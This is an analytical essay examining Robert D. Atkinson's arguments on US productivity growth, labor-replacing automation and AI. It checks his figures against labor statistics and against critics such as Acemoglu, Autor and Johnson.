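# Robert D. Atkinson on artificial intelligence and productivity growth

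## Atkinson's account of the US productivity slowdown and its remedy

Robert D. Atkinson is a Washington policy analyst. He argues that slow productivity growth is a central economic problem of the United States and that the main remedy is automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. In 2006 he founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit think tank that works on science and technology policy. He was its president for twenty years and is now a senior fellow. According to ITIF's biographical page, *Robert D. Atkinson*, his doctorate is in city and regional planning, not economics, and he worked at the Congressional Office of Technology Assessment, a state economic council in Rhode Island and the Progressive Policy Institute before founding ITIF. Every administration from Clinton's to Biden's appointed him to an advisory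 body.

Atkinson set out his argument most fully in *Think Like an Enterprise*, published in May 2016, well before the present boom in AI. He wrote that living standards can keep rising only if productivity does, because there is a limit to how many people can work and for how many hours. AI has a modest place in the report, alongside robots, driverless vehicles and longer-lasting roof shingles.

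### What productivity is and where it grows

Productivity is output per unit of input. Atkinson gives the example of a barber who used to cut ten people's hair in eight hours and, with better clippers, now cuts twelve in the same time. Her labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, has risen by 20 percent. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, including machines and energy as well as labor. If the new clippers cost more than the two extra haircuts are worth, her labor productivity still rises by 20 percent, but her total factor productivity falls.

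This definition excludes some things that people take for productivity gains. Working longer hours raises input along with output. Atkinson thinks moving a factory to a low-wage country makes goods cheaper but probably lowers productivity, since firms there tend to use fewer machines. He does count greater durability as a gain. If shingles last twice as long, the roofer works no faster, but a country needs half as many hours of roofing per century.

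A nation's average productivity can rise because its industries each become more efficient, which Atkinson calls the growth effect, or because the efficient industries take a larger share of the economy, which he calls the shift effect. China gained from a shift when farm workers moved into factories. In his view, the United States was hurt by one in the 2000s, when it lost more than three million manufacturing jobs and activity moved into less productive services. Most governments pursue the shift effect by seeking more high-technology exporters, which he thinks is short-sighted for any large economy. If a car plant in a small city becomes more efficient, most of the benefit goes to car buyers elsewhere, but if a local shop does, the benefit stays in town as lower prices. A large country's economy consists mostly of local activities such as shops, hospitals, schools and offices. He calculates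 that India could raise its standard of living by more than 10 percent just by bringing retail banking and retail trade, then at 9 and 6 percent of US productivity, up to 30 percent.

US data support him on this. In 2019, ITIF's *Why Federal R&D Policy Needs to Prioritize Productivity to Drive Growth*, which reuses many passages of his earlier text, cited an OECD finding that gains within industries made up over 90 percent of US productivity growth from 2000 to 2011. On this view, a technology such as AI contributes to productivity growth less through the companies that sell it than through its use in every other industry.

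### The slowdown and its causes

US productivity growth has changed pace several times since the Second World War. The table below lists the rates Atkinson uses for the private business sector. The last column shows how long output per hour would take to double at each rate.

| Period | Annual growth in labor productivity | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.81% | 25 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.52% | 46 |
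| 1995–2008 | 2.42% | 29 |
| 2008–2015 | 1.21% | 58 |

Three years later ITIF still put growth since 2008 at 1.2 percent a year, half the rate of the 13 years before.

Atkinson believes that official statistics overstated productivity growth between 1995 and 2008 by at least 20 percent, largely because of how statisticians count improvements in computers. Correcting only those figures would lower the earlier rate to about 2 percent and make the fall closer to 0.8 of a percentage point than 1.2. But he also describes the more recent figures as overstated, by about 25 percent, and if the same error affects both periods, the rate did halve.

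Atkinson offers his explanation as a set of hypotheses. He sets aside the business cycle as a cause, citing a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He takes mismeasurement more seriously. Pennsylvania printed 2 million maps in 2000 and well under half as many in 2012 because people had turned to their phones, and the statistics miss most of what those people gained. He still doubts that such gains come close to explaining the measured slowdown.

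Atkinson also does not accept that firms simply need time to learn to use new technology. The best-known version of that idea comes from the economic historian Paul David, who pointed out that factories took more than thirty years to make full use of electric motors. Atkinson answers that the motors were still becoming more powerful and easier to use for most of those years. He adds that the common information technologies of 2016 had been around for almost twenty years and were getting easier to use.

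Atkinson is left with three explanations for the slowdown. Companies bought too few new tools; investment in equipment and software, adjusted for quality, peaked in 2001. Some tools were no use to the first buyer, since a shop gains nothing by accepting digital signatures if none of its customers has one. And many firms that did buy new tools gained little from them. Both the OECD and the McKinsey Global Institute found a widening gap between the most productive firms and the rest, and Atkinson cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Adam Saunders in which the firms that gained most from information technology had also reorganized themselves, for instance by giving front-line staff more authority and tying pay to performance. This is hard to reconcile with his reply to David, because one would expect a long delay if firms have to reorganize around their software before they benefit from it.

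Atkinson attributes the slowdown partly to where the economy stands on the current wave of technology, which he calls perhaps the most important question. His 2005 book, *The Past and Future of America's Economy*, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in arguing that major technologies arrive in waves lasting about fifty years. Each wave follows an S-curve, starting slowly, climbing steeply, and leveling off once the technology has matured and nearly everyone has it. Electromechanical goods drove growth until the mid-1970s, and computing and the internet did so from the 1990s. By 2016, he judged that the computing wave was closer to its end than its middle. For example, moving from a dial-up modem to early broadband multiplied speed by 36 and made internet video possible, while the next upgrade multiplied it by six and mostly improved existing uses.

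The broadband example is persuasive about broadband, but the evidence for the timing of the waves is weaker. Two slumps since 1947 are little evidence for a fifty-year cycle, and his footnotes for both the cycle's length and the expected lull between waves lead back to his own book. He also passes quickly over a rival cause. He notes that analysts estimate the movement of business between firms and industries was adding a full percentage point less to US productivity growth than it did in the 1980s. That is nearly the size of the whole slowdown, though the comparison is inexact because the 1980s were also a slow decade. Yet he does not list it as a separate cause.

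### Why he rejected both Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Two forecasts dominated the debate in 2016. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, expected stagnation. He argued that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine had powered growth into the 1970s and that nothing since compared with them. Invention after 2000, in his view, had gone into entertainment and communication devices that did little for labor productivity. The online summary of ITIF's report *Think Like an Enterprise* (2016) described Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, as the popularizer of the opposite forecast, "exponential acceleration". ITIF's press release (2016) called him a productivity Pollyanna.

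Atkinson agreed with Gordon that the digital wave was flattening, but disagreed about whether the flattening would last. He complained that Gordon judged inventions by whether they changed the physical world, and so missed software that makes existing planes, factories and cities run better. Gordon's 784-page book had nothing on electronic commerce between businesses, which Atkinson considers more important for productivity than online shopping. He also recalled that near the end of the Great Depression, shortly before the strongest growth on record, Alvin Hansen told American economists not to count on new industries as rich in investment opportunities as the old ones.

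Atkinson's best evidence that technology has not run out of possibilities is the OECD's finding that productivity growth slowed at other firms but not at the leading ones, which should have slowed too if it had. The finding leaves open whether ordinary firms can copy the leaders, and Atkinson himself suspects that something about information technology makes it hard for all of them to benefit.

Atkinson had two main arguments against the optimists. The first was that computing was improving more slowly, with processor speeds rising 43 percent a year from 1978 to 2003 but 22 percent a year from 2003 to 2010. The second was that much of the economy consists of physical or personal work, such as building, nursing and policing, which faster chips barely affect. His third argument, which is weaker, was that exponential innovation would mean exponentially rising growth rates and 4.4 million US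 patents a year within a decade, compared with 542,000 in 2013. But anything that grows by a constant percentage grows exponentially, including an economy growing at 2 percent a year. The argument works against people who predict that growth itself will speed up without limit, as Ray Kurzweil does. It is less effective against Brynjolfsson and his co-author Andrew McAfee, whose views the chapter on forecasts represents with one short quotation about technical progress.

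Atkinson therefore took a middle position. He expected the next wave to be about as strong as earlier ones but no stronger, so with the right policies, rich nations could at best return to the growth of the 1950s and 1960s. One sentence in the report is inconsistent with that limit. It puts the best case for the next wave at 2 to 4 percentage points, apparently on top of the historical average. Since the four periods in the table average a little over 2 percent, that would mean growth of 4 to 6 percent a year, compared with 3.1 percent in the 1960s.

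Atkinson was too cautious about timing. He thought AI and robotics were at least two decades from the stage that the personal computer and the internet had reached in 1995, when they were reasonably powerful, easy to use and affordable. AI chatbots that fit that description reached the public within seven years.

### The remedy: an economy run like an enterprise

Many economists who share Atkinson's worry about productivity think government can do little to raise it. Paul Krugman called productivity almost everything in the long run, but when asked what to do about it, he answered "Nothing." Alan Blinder wrote that economists had no recipe for adding a percentage point to long-run growth. Atkinson blames this pessimism on the two schools that dominate American economics. In his account, neoclassical economists want prices to allocate resources without interference, neo-Keynesians want enough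 spending to keep everyone employed, and neither group studies how companies get work done. He wants governments to think of the economy as one large enterprise, with some tasks that no single firm has a reason to do.

Firms leave these jobs undone for several reasons. According to studies Atkinson cites, a company that buys new equipment captures only about half of the total benefit, because suppliers, partners and departing employees carry the knowledge elsewhere. Managers with stock options favor this quarter's earnings. In some professions, the people who decide whether to automate are the people whose work would be automated. Atkinson asks, for example, why professors would embrace online courses that need fewer professors.

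Atkinson therefore wants productivity to be the first goal of economic policy, ahead of stable prices, low unemployment, and even "defending liberty, or promoting equality". He would make a dedicated agency responsible for it. Australia and New Zealand already have productivity commissions, but he thinks they focus too much on getting market conditions right.

Atkinson would use tax credits and faster write-offs to encourage companies to buy equipment. He cites Ben Bernanke's estimate that raising the investment tax credit by one percentage point increases net equipment investment by 1.9 percent in the first year. He would also make labor more expensive, through a minimum wage that rises with inflation and less low-skill immigration, to give employers more reason to automate. He holds that workers replaced by machines find jobs elsewhere. IndustryWeek, in a generally admiring summary, listed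 the minimum wage proposal among his more controversial ideas, along with ending tax and regulatory favors for small business, and complained that he had overlooked lean production methods.

Under Atkinson's remedy, government would go first on platform technologies, the systems that many organizations have to adopt together. With phone payments, for example, shops won't install terminals until customers have the right phones, and customers won't ask for those phones until shops have terminals. Japan and South Korea overcame this problem because banks, phone companies, retailers and public agencies moved at the same time. Atkinson suggests that the US government could do something similar for digital signatures by offering one to everyone who gets a passport.

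Atkinson would direct public research money to technology that reduces the need for labor. He objected that the National Science Foundation's National Robotics Initiative funded only robots that complement workers. He wanted robots that could replace janitors and waiters, and AI that could replace insurance agents and accountants.

Finally, Atkinson proposed a separate strategy for each industry, using construction as his worked example. US construction productivity had fallen over forty years. The average firm had fewer than ten employees, research spending ran at about a twenty-fifth of the manufacturing rate, and customers bought buildings too seldom to become demanding. He wanted government, often the largest customer, to require shared digital building models, as Britain had decided to do. He also wanted it to pay for joint research and press states to adopt more uniform building codes.

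Atkinson's program gives the state an active role. He would even have it limit the size of the financial sector, which he thinks draws talent and capital away from more productive work. He also wants markets to be competitive, and he criticizes car dealers, taxi companies and estate agents who use the law to keep newcomers out.

### How much it could add

Atkinson writes that the gain from such policies is "impossible to estimate", and in the next sentence that rich countries could quite possibly add 1 percentage point or more to annual labor productivity growth. An endnote explains that an earlier edition had wrongly printed "1 percent". The difference matters because raising a 1.2 percent growth rate by 1 percent barely changes it, while adding one percentage point takes it to 2.2 percent. The press release kept the old wording and left out the admission that the gain is impossible to estimate.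 In it, ITIF estimated that the increase would make the US economy $2.3 trillion larger within ten years. An extra percentage point a year for ten years compounds to about 10 percent of output, so the estimate is reasonable if growth does rise by that much. But Atkinson does not derive the one-point increase from a model or a tally of individual policies.

Another of the report's figures is too high. Atkinson claims that a return to the growth rate of 1995 to 2004, which he gives as 2.7 percent a year, would raise GDP and income per head by 180 percent in 25 years. Growth at that rate would raise them by 95 percent in 25 years, and a 180 percent rise would take nearly 39 years.

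By 2019 the hoped-for gain had doubled to two percentage points a year. ITIF asked Congress for an additional $40 billion a year for research aimed at productivity, and calculated what would happen to output and the national debt if growth then rose from the 1.4 percent projected by the Congressional Budget Office to 3.4 percent. The evidence in the same report suggests a far smaller gain. The report puts federal research spending at about $121 billion and the business share of all US research at two-thirds, so $40 billion would increase the national total by 11 percent at most. Its middle estimate, from David Coe and Elhanan Helpman, is that 1 percent more accumulated research raises GDP by 0.23 percent. On these figures, the extra spending would make the economy roughly 2 to 3 percent larger, a one-time gain that would take years to build up. Two extra points of growth would make it about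 34 percent larger in fifteen years. Research chosen for its effect on productivity may well have above-average returns, and ITIF also wanted a bigger research tax credit, but it conceded that few if any studies had tried to identify which fields have the highest returns.

Don Drummond, of the Centre for the Study of Living Standards in Canada, saw the same weakness in Atkinson's policy proposals. He was a friendly reader, and Atkinson had quoted him on why standard market reforms had disappointed in Canada. In *New and Promising Ideas in the Productivity Field* (2016), Drummond found the strategy the most interesting part of the report and expected many to agree that weak productivity called for different approaches. But it troubled him that Atkinson proposed no stringent test for new interventions. Drummond wrote that each should have to pass a benefit-cost analysis, and that someone should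 check whether countries that had already tried parts of the program had become more productive.

Atkinson gives results for only a few of the foreign programs he mentions. A Taiwanese tax credit for automation cost the government NT$7.8 billion and, by the figures he cites, brought in NT$13.3 billion through faster growth. More often he names a program without its results, as with Norway's construction research, or only suggests that it had an effect. For example, he writes that a 600-person state institute "may be one reason" why construction productivity grew ten times faster in South Korea than in the United States.

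## His case for automation that replaces workers

After AI chatbots spread and technology executives began to predict mass unemployment, Atkinson defended automation that replaces workers at greater length than he had in 2016. Atkinson (2023) made the case soberly in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI. He was more combative in two ITIF commentaries, *Why America Must Embrace Job-Killing Technology* (June 2025) and *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (August 2026).

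### The argument step by step

Atkinson starts from the same premise as in his 2016 report, that living standards can keep rising only if workers produce more per hour. He holds that much of the increase in hourly output comes from doing old tasks with less labor, as farmers did when they bought tractors.

Atkinson argues that the savings from automation create jobs elsewhere in the economy. He gives the example of an insurance company that uses AI to process claims and cuts its workforce by 10 percent. The people who lose their jobs may be hurt, but millions of customers pay slightly lower premiums. They spend the difference on other things, and the businesses that sell those things hire more workers. Savings that turn into higher wages or profits have a similar effect. In his view, people who expect automation to cause lasting unemployment commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that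 there is a fixed amount of work to do. He expects most of the new jobs to be in familiar occupations, such as personal training.

If this argument is right, a government that backs only AI that assists workers gives up some potential growth. ITIF reported at the time of the Senate forum that Atkinson wants policy to support "both AI that complements workers as well as AI that replaces workers".

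The historical record supports Atkinson on the total number of jobs. US productivity has risen about sevenfold since 1900, yet unemployment in 2023 was no higher than it was then. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, usually speak for labor, but they too concluded that AI is unlikely to be a direct threat to jobs or wages, provided that total spending in the economy holds up. Atkinson trusts the Federal Reserve to keep spending up. The institute's economists are less trusting, because they think policymakers have let unemployment run too high for decades.

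They also disagree with him about who gets the savings. They say that only the best-paid tenth of workers have had wage growth close to productivity growth since the late 1970s, and they blame lost bargaining power, not technology. Atkinson denies that workers have stopped benefiting. If the institute is right, automation still makes the country richer, but ordinary workers get their share only with help from policies such as the inflation-linked minimum wage he proposed in 2016.

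His argument also depends on people remaining better or cheaper than machines at something. In 2023 he listed many tasks that AI could not do, including fighting fires, repairing plumbing and teaching children, but also consulting and legislating, which are largely desk work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the economist Anton Korinek expects that if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), workers will not ultimately benefit as they did from the Industrial Revolution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the old ones. The historical record can't settle this, because people still had to do most of the thinking when they used earlier machines.

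### Half of all jobs in a decade

In the June 2025 commentary, Atkinson wrote that nothing would make him happier than to see 50 percent of American jobs automated "over the next decade or so". He added that this would double living standards.

Suppose that 100 workers produce one unit each, and that machines take over the jobs of 50 of them with no loss of output. If none of the displaced workers finds another job, output stays at 100. If they all find jobs in which they produce as much as before, output rises to 150. For output to reach 200, each displaced worker has to produce two units.

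So living standards double only if everyone displaced becomes as productive as the new, doubled average, and even then the calculation leaves out the cost of the machines. Atkinson told the Senate forum that, in a 2018 ITIF analysis, the occupations at highest risk of automation had the lowest median wage, $32,380. That analysis predates large language models, which he thinks may affect more office work. But if low-wage jobs are automated first, many of the people in them would have to produce far more than twice what they do now to reach the doubled average.

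The growth rates are just as demanding, since doubling output per person in ten years takes about 7.2 percent a year and even the 50 percent gain takes 4.1 percent. At 3.4 percent, the rate ITIF had hoped for in 2019, doubling takes about 21 years. In 2016 Atkinson had thought that rich countries could at best return to the growth of the 1950s and 1960s, which was far below 7 percent. The wish did not change ITIF's expectations either. Three months later, ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025) described the lucky outcome as a rise in productivity growth from around 1 percent a year to 2 percent, and ITIF's *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026) described it as a rise from around 1.5 percent to 3 percent. Output per hour would double in 35 years at 2 percent and in 23 years at 3 percent.

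### The case for pro-worker AI

The MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) develop an alternative in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They argue that expertise earns good pay when it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards, whose job almost anyone can learn in three days, earn about $40,000, while controllers, whose job takes years to learn, earn about $145,000.

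The economists sort new technologies into five kinds and think that all five usually raise productivity. The table gives their examples and verdicts.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting (workers do their present tasks better) | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
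| Capital-augmenting (existing machines improve) | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automating (machines take over tasks) | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling (less-trained people do experts' tasks) | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating (people do work that did not exist) | Fiber-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

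A better cable stripper can leave electricians worse off if the price of an installation falls faster than the number of installations rises. New tasks don't carry this risk, because hardly any established workers have the skills they require and could be undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They consider this new work the main reason automation hasn't steadily shrunk labor's share of income. But new work doesn't always reach the people who need it. After 1980, much of it required more education than displaced factory and office workers had.

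They think the market supplies too little pro-worker AI. Some firms automate to get rid of workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, even when this lowers productivity. AI companies keep building the automation software they already know how to sell, and much of the field treats AGI as the highest goal.

Their nine proposals begin with health care and education, where government pays much of the bill and can shape what hospitals and schools buy. Government would also hire AI experts, direct research grants toward tools that work with people, and run prize competitions. Firms would face equal tax rates on hiring workers and on buying equipment or software. The remaining proposals would tighten merger review, give workers more say, legally protect people whose expertise companies use to train AI, and loosen occupational licensing.

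An official awarding grants for pro-worker AI would have little basis for deciding which tools qualify. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work, but they guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to direct and monitor its delivery drivers. They attribute the difference between the two tools to intention. They also concede that they have no wage data for the electricians' tool they recommend, and only anecdotal evidence that AI investment leans toward automation.

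### Atkinson's reply

Atkinson writes that he disagrees with nearly everything in the paper. His main objection is that under the economists' standard, farmers would have gotten a better hand tool for planting seeds instead of the tractor.

Atkinson is right that only one of the five kinds of technology passes their test outright and that they label the cable-installing robot "not pro-worker", but he wrongly takes that label to mean the robot should not exist. They ask what is wrong with automation and answer, "Nothing, fundamentally," and none of their nine proposals would ban or cap it. Atkinson quotes their statement that technologies failing the test are not necessarily undesirable, but he dismisses it as a way to avoid being called Luddites. He also classes the tractor as labor-augmenting, a category whose effect on workers is ambiguous in their table.

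He misreports them on two other points. He says they warn that "AI will accelerate these worrisome trends", meaning rising inequality, weak wages and a falling labor share. In the paper, those words describe a widespread concern among policymakers, scholars and others, although the economists themselves do argue that automation increases inequality. He also accuses them of assuming that laid-off workers never work again. They actually assume that displaced cable installers will take other jobs, but worry that the installers' skills will be worth little in those jobs. Atkinson disagrees, arguing that many skills transfer easily between industries, but he gives no figures.

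His summary of their policies is more faithful to the text. They directly disagree with him on taxes, since they believe the tax code already favors software over hiring and want it to treat the two equally, whereas he wanted more generous write-offs for equipment. He leaves out their proposal to loosen occupational licensing, which he would probably like, since he has complained about trades that use the law to keep newcomers out.

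Atkinson's case is most persuasive for unpleasant work. He cites a University of Chicago analysis that found particularly low job satisfaction among waiters, cashiers, laborers and hand packers, and he wants machines to do more of this work. Acemoglu and colleagues have less reason to object than he supposes, since they write that automating a task people can master in a few hours destroys little expertise. But low satisfaction among cashiers doesn't show that a cashier who loses the job will find a better one.

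### What happens to displaced workers

Atkinson cites a federal survey, conducted every two years, as evidence that displaced workers recover. Its main figures cover people who lost a job they had held for at least three years because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position. He reports that roughly 66 percent had found new jobs, including 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54, and that most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. These claims match the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024), which puts the share earning at least as much at 62 percent.

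The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its next survey, *Worker Displacement* (2026), on August 27, 2026, after his commentary. Reemployment had barely changed, at 66.1 percent overall and 72.9 percent at ages 25 to 54. But only 49 percent of those who had gone from one full-time job to another earned as much as before, so his "majority" no longer holds. More than a quarter had taken a pay cut of at least 20 percent, according to the accompanying table, *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*. The share who match their old pay varies a good deal. The bureau put it at 43 percent for people displaced in 2001–03 and 65 percent in its January 2020 survey.

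These pay figures cover only people who returned to full-time work. In January 2026, 18.3 percent of the displaced were unemployed, 15.7 percent had left the labor force, and some of the rest worked part time or for themselves. Multiplying the published rates suggests that only about a quarter of those who lost full-time jobs were back in full-time jobs that paid at least as well, compared with about a third two years earlier. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people who had worked full time found jobs at the same rate as everyone else. Some of those without work had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, and more of them will find work. But the bureau compares new pay with old pay, not with what people would be earning if they had kept their jobs.

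The survey has no category for automation. The closest is probably an abolished position, and in the edition Atkinson used, only 57.9 percent of people in that group had new jobs, compared with about 70 percent of those displaced for the other two reasons. The figures support his claim that displacement rarely shuts people out of work permanently, but they fit less well with his comparison of job loss to sore muscles after a workout.

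### Six weeks of churn

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), Atkinson responded that losing half of those jobs over five years would equal "only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn".

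The calculation behind this appears in ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026). Entry-level white-collar jobs make up less than 15 percent of the labor force, so losing half of them over five years means losing about 2.6 million a year. Employers lay off or fire around 20 million people a year, so 2.6 million equals nearly seven weeks of layoffs and firings. But the loss over all five years is 13 million, or about 34 weeks' worth, so the version in Reason understates the five-year loss by a factor of five.

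The 20 million figure is sound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts layoffs and firings at 1.6 million in October 2026, or about 19 million a year. But churn includes people whose employers promptly replace them, while Amodei was talking about jobs that no one would fill again. A restaurant that fires a waiter on Friday and hires another on Monday adds to churn, but the job is still there. In the same month, 5.2 million people left or lost jobs, most of them by quitting, and employers hired 5.4 million.

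Displacement is a closer comparison because it leaves out most ordinary firings. The Congressional Research Service's *Long-Tenured Displaced Workers* gives 57.8 million layoffs and discharges for 2015 to 2017, but only 6.8 million displaced workers. From 2023 to 2025, employers displaced 7.4 million people, including those with short tenure, or about 2.5 million a year. Another 2.6 million a year would roughly double that for five years, with the losses concentrated among people starting office careers. If none of the 13 million found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 7.5 percentage points from around 4 percent now, enough to reach the lower end of Amodei's range. Atkinson's case therefore depends on how quickly other jobs appear, which the comparison with churn does not show.

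Layoff figures also miss jobs that employers never offer, as when a law firm stops hiring graduates. Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson, working with the payroll company ADP, still found a relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Critics have blamed the decline on interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology.

So far the wider labor market looks more as Atkinson expects. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research judged in *What is really happening to jobs?* that AI's effect on overall employment is probably small, though it may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. In November 2025, ITIF (2025) recommended watching the share of jobs lost each quarter at shrinking and closing workplaces. That share stayed between 5.4 and 6.0 percent of private employment throughout 2025, according to the Bureau of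 Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026).

### Bentham, Rawls and retraining

Atkinson thinks the dispute is fundamentally about ethics. He sides with Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who argued for the greatest good of the greatest number. He blames hostility to automation on the American philosopher John Rawls, who he says put protecting the least advantaged ahead of overall progress. He quotes Rawls on pursuing objectives "similarly to everyone's advantage" and concludes that automation would be impossible in a Rawlsian world, because even a change that helped 99.999 percent of people would harm the rest.

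In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls allowed economic inequalities if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He applied this test to a society's basic institutions, not to each layoff. He did not hold that no change may leave anyone worse off, a rule closer to what economists call the Pareto criterion. He would not object to an economy that automates freely if, together with its taxes, schools and unemployment insurance, it gave its poorest members better prospects than the alternatives. A skilled electrician whose specialty loses its value may not be among the least advantaged, the group that most concerned Rawls. Atkinson is right that Rawls would not accept worse prospects for the poorest in exchange for a larger total.

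Bentham also supports Atkinson's case less than Atkinson assumes, because a utilitarian has to weigh how much each person gains or loses as well as how many gain. In the insurance example, millions of customers save a little, while a few employees may lose a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking job loss to early death and family breakup, both of which Bentham would have counted as harms.

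Atkinson's proposals for displaced workers would meet part of Rawls's demand. In a postscript to the June 2025 commentary, he wrote that the US system for helping them "needs serious improvement". He had earlier proposed to the Senate forum a higher federal tax on employers to pay for better unemployment insurance, a requirement that states let people train without losing their benefits, and a good national website for job seekers. He noted that in 2015 the United States ranked 33rd of 34 countries in spending on such help as a share of GDP. But he would speed up automation without waiting for these changes, so people who lost their jobs in the meantime would depend on the existing system.

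## AI hype, measured productivity and the value of faster growth

American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in 2025, but economists had trouble finding its effect in national productivity statistics. Atkinson thinks this is normal. In a February 2026 essay for The Ripon Forum, the magazine of a centrist Republican group, he wrote that AI could well bring "a few hiccups now, followed by robust, sustained growth".

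### The hype cycle

Atkinson applies the hype cycle, a model from the research firm Gartner, to AI. In this model, people first expect a new technology to change everything. When it doesn't do so quickly, they fall into a "trough of disillusionment". Many technologies then reach a "plateau of productivity", where they are widely used and bring important benefits, though smaller ones than people first claimed. In early 2026 Atkinson thought AI was entering the trough. He cited an MIT study in which most companies using AI were not getting the results they wanted, and he expected more findings like it.

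Atkinson's precedent for AI hype is the dot-com boom, when the lobbyist Tony Podesta renamed his firm Podesta.com. He writes that investors of that time were "not wrong; just too early", because Google, Facebook and the iPhone came a few years later. This is a fair account of the industry but not of productivity, the measure he cares about most. By the figures he used in 2016, US labor productivity grew twice as fast from 1995 to 2008, a period that includes both the bubble and the crash, as it did over the next seven years, when smartphones and social media were reaching nearly everyone.

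The hype cycle also has no timetable, and some technologies never leave the trough. One would therefore expect a disappointing study whether AI raises productivity in five years or never does. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes a more specific mechanism, the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend money on training and redesigning their work, which can lower measured productivity, and the gains come later. But the center concedes that flat statistics also fit the rival view that gains will stay modest even after AI has spread, because AI affects too small a share of the economy or is badly suited to the most valuable work.

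In 2016 Atkinson rejected the idea that firms just needed time to learn to use new technology. The Ripon essay relies on such a delay and does not mention his earlier position. He could defend the change, since ChatGPT was little more than three years old in February 2026, far newer than the technologies he discussed in 2016.

### Whom he accuses of overselling

In the essay, Atkinson blames unnamed "pundits and AI leaders" for telling the public that AI is more important than the invention of fire. He thinks this round of hype differs from earlier ones because most of it is about how bad things will get. He returned to the subject on September 18, 2026, in "AI Triumphalists Complain About the Fear They Induce", a post in his Substack newsletter, *In the Arena*. In the post, he says AI's supposed "champions" should stop selling fear if they don't want people to be afraid.

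Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) warned in March that the public might one day hesitate to buy AI because the executives selling it had taught people to fear it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is one executive who has given frightening warnings about AI. Atkinson had disputed his forecast of vanishing office jobs the year before.

Predictions of mass unemployment and of explosive growth often assume that AI will soon do most work better than people can. Atkinson doesn't accept that assumption, so he can dismiss both without contradicting himself. But he has not always been as restrained as he is in the essay. Eight months before it appeared, he wrote of automating half of all American jobs in about a decade and doubling living standards. This was a hope rather than a forecast, but the number is as large as many he objects to.

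### What an extra point of growth would be worth

Atkinson spoke at a joint roundtable of two House Oversight subcommittees on April 16, 2026. According to ITIF, he said that raising annual productivity growth one percentage point above the baseline would make GDP 22 percent larger by 2045 and cut annual deficits by $640 billion. ITIF's 2019 fiscal projections had assumed a larger increase of two percentage points.

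The 22 percent comes from compounding. An economy that grows an extra 1 percent each year for twenty years ends up 1.01 to the 20th power, or 1.22, times as large as it would have been. (Compounding the exact ratio of 2.8 percent growth to 1.8 percent growth, 1.028/1.018, gives nearly the same result, 21.6 percent.) The calculation assumes that growth rises by the full point from the first year. If the gain instead built up evenly over ten years and then held at one point, GDP would be about 17 percent larger. It also assumes that people work as many hours as before. If automation reduced total hours by 5 percent, a 22 percent rise in output per hour would make GDP only about 16 percent larger.

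ITIF's summary gives no calculation for the $640 billion, but we can check it roughly. US GDP is about $30 trillion, and the federal government collects around 17 percent of it in revenue. An economy 22 percent larger would produce another $6.6 trillion and, at the same tax share, about $1.1 trillion more in federal revenue. Atkinson's figure is well below that, so it could hold even if some of the extra revenue did not materialize.

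Several effects could substantially reduce Atkinson's $640 billion. Income and payroll taxes provide most federal revenue and fall mainly on wages. If AI moves income from employees to the owners of software and data centers, the government may collect a smaller share of a larger economy. Spending would rise too, because Social Security ties new retirees' benefits to average wages. Faster growth also tends to push up interest rates, since companies want to borrow more when investment pays better. Federal debt held by the public is roughly as large as a year's GDP, so once the government has refinanced its old debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs it about $300 billion a year, nearly half of the $640 billion.

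Neither calculation refers to AI. The extra point would be worth the same if it came from better management or faster building permits. Atkinson's figures are a good reason to want faster growth, but they don't show whether AI can produce it.

### Is there still a productivity crisis?

At the roundtable Atkinson spoke of "America's decade-long productivity crisis", but the phrase better describes an earlier decade. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) report that US nonfarm labor productivity grew an average of 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. That was 1.2 percentage points faster than from 2012 to 2017, which implies an earlier rate of about 0.8 percent. Most of the ten years before April 2026 therefore fell in the period of faster growth.

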